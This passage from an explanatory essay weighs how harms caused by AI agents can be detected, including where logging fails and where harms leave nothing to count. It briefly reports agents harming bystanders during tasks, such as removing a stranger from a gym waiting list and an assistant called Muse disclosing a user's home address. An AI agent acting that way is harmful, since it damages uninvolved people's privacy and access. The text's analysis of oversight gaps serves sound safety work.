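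The method doesn't cover agents whose owners run the model on their own machines, and it requires the model companies to keep logs and cooperate. It also works only if the agent returns to the service. A price monitor that queries the same service all day will eventually read a marker, but the agent that removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list may have had no reason to return.

### Where there is nothing to count

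Some harms change nothing that the victim can check. The database held the same records after Van Buren searched it for a licence plate, and a client list stays in its folder after someone copies it. Counts, checksums and backups can't detect either harm. A decoy might catch the person who copies the list. Otherwise, the first sign may be a competitor calling all the clients.

Other harms are easy to detect but impossible to undo. Matt Robb could see in his messages that Muse had given a stranger his home address, but restoring a backup would not undo the disclosure. For messages, payments to fraudsters and leaked secrets, a delay before the action is more useful than any check afterwards.

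Harm can also be spread too thinly for anyone to report it. If an agent's queries slow a service by a tenth of a second for a million customers, they lose about 28 hours in total, but none of them has a reason to complain. The company could find the delay in its average response time, because it can measure the effect across all customers. Nobody keeps a comparable figure for the effect of AI companions on people's relationships, another of Hoffmann's examples of a broad harm. She adds that the AI Incident Database depends on journalists, so it overrepresents whatever attracts attention.

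Finally, checking for damage can catch harm that nobody foresaw, but only if the harm affects something that somebody already measures. Suppose a colleague's nightly build copies a file from somebody else's branch, and that branch is deleted. No rule protected her, but her build fails the next morning and she can ask for the branch back. If the branch instead held the only instructions for restarting an old billing system, no test would fail and no count would be wrong. Nobody would miss the instructions until the system stopped two years later, long after the server had discarded its copy.
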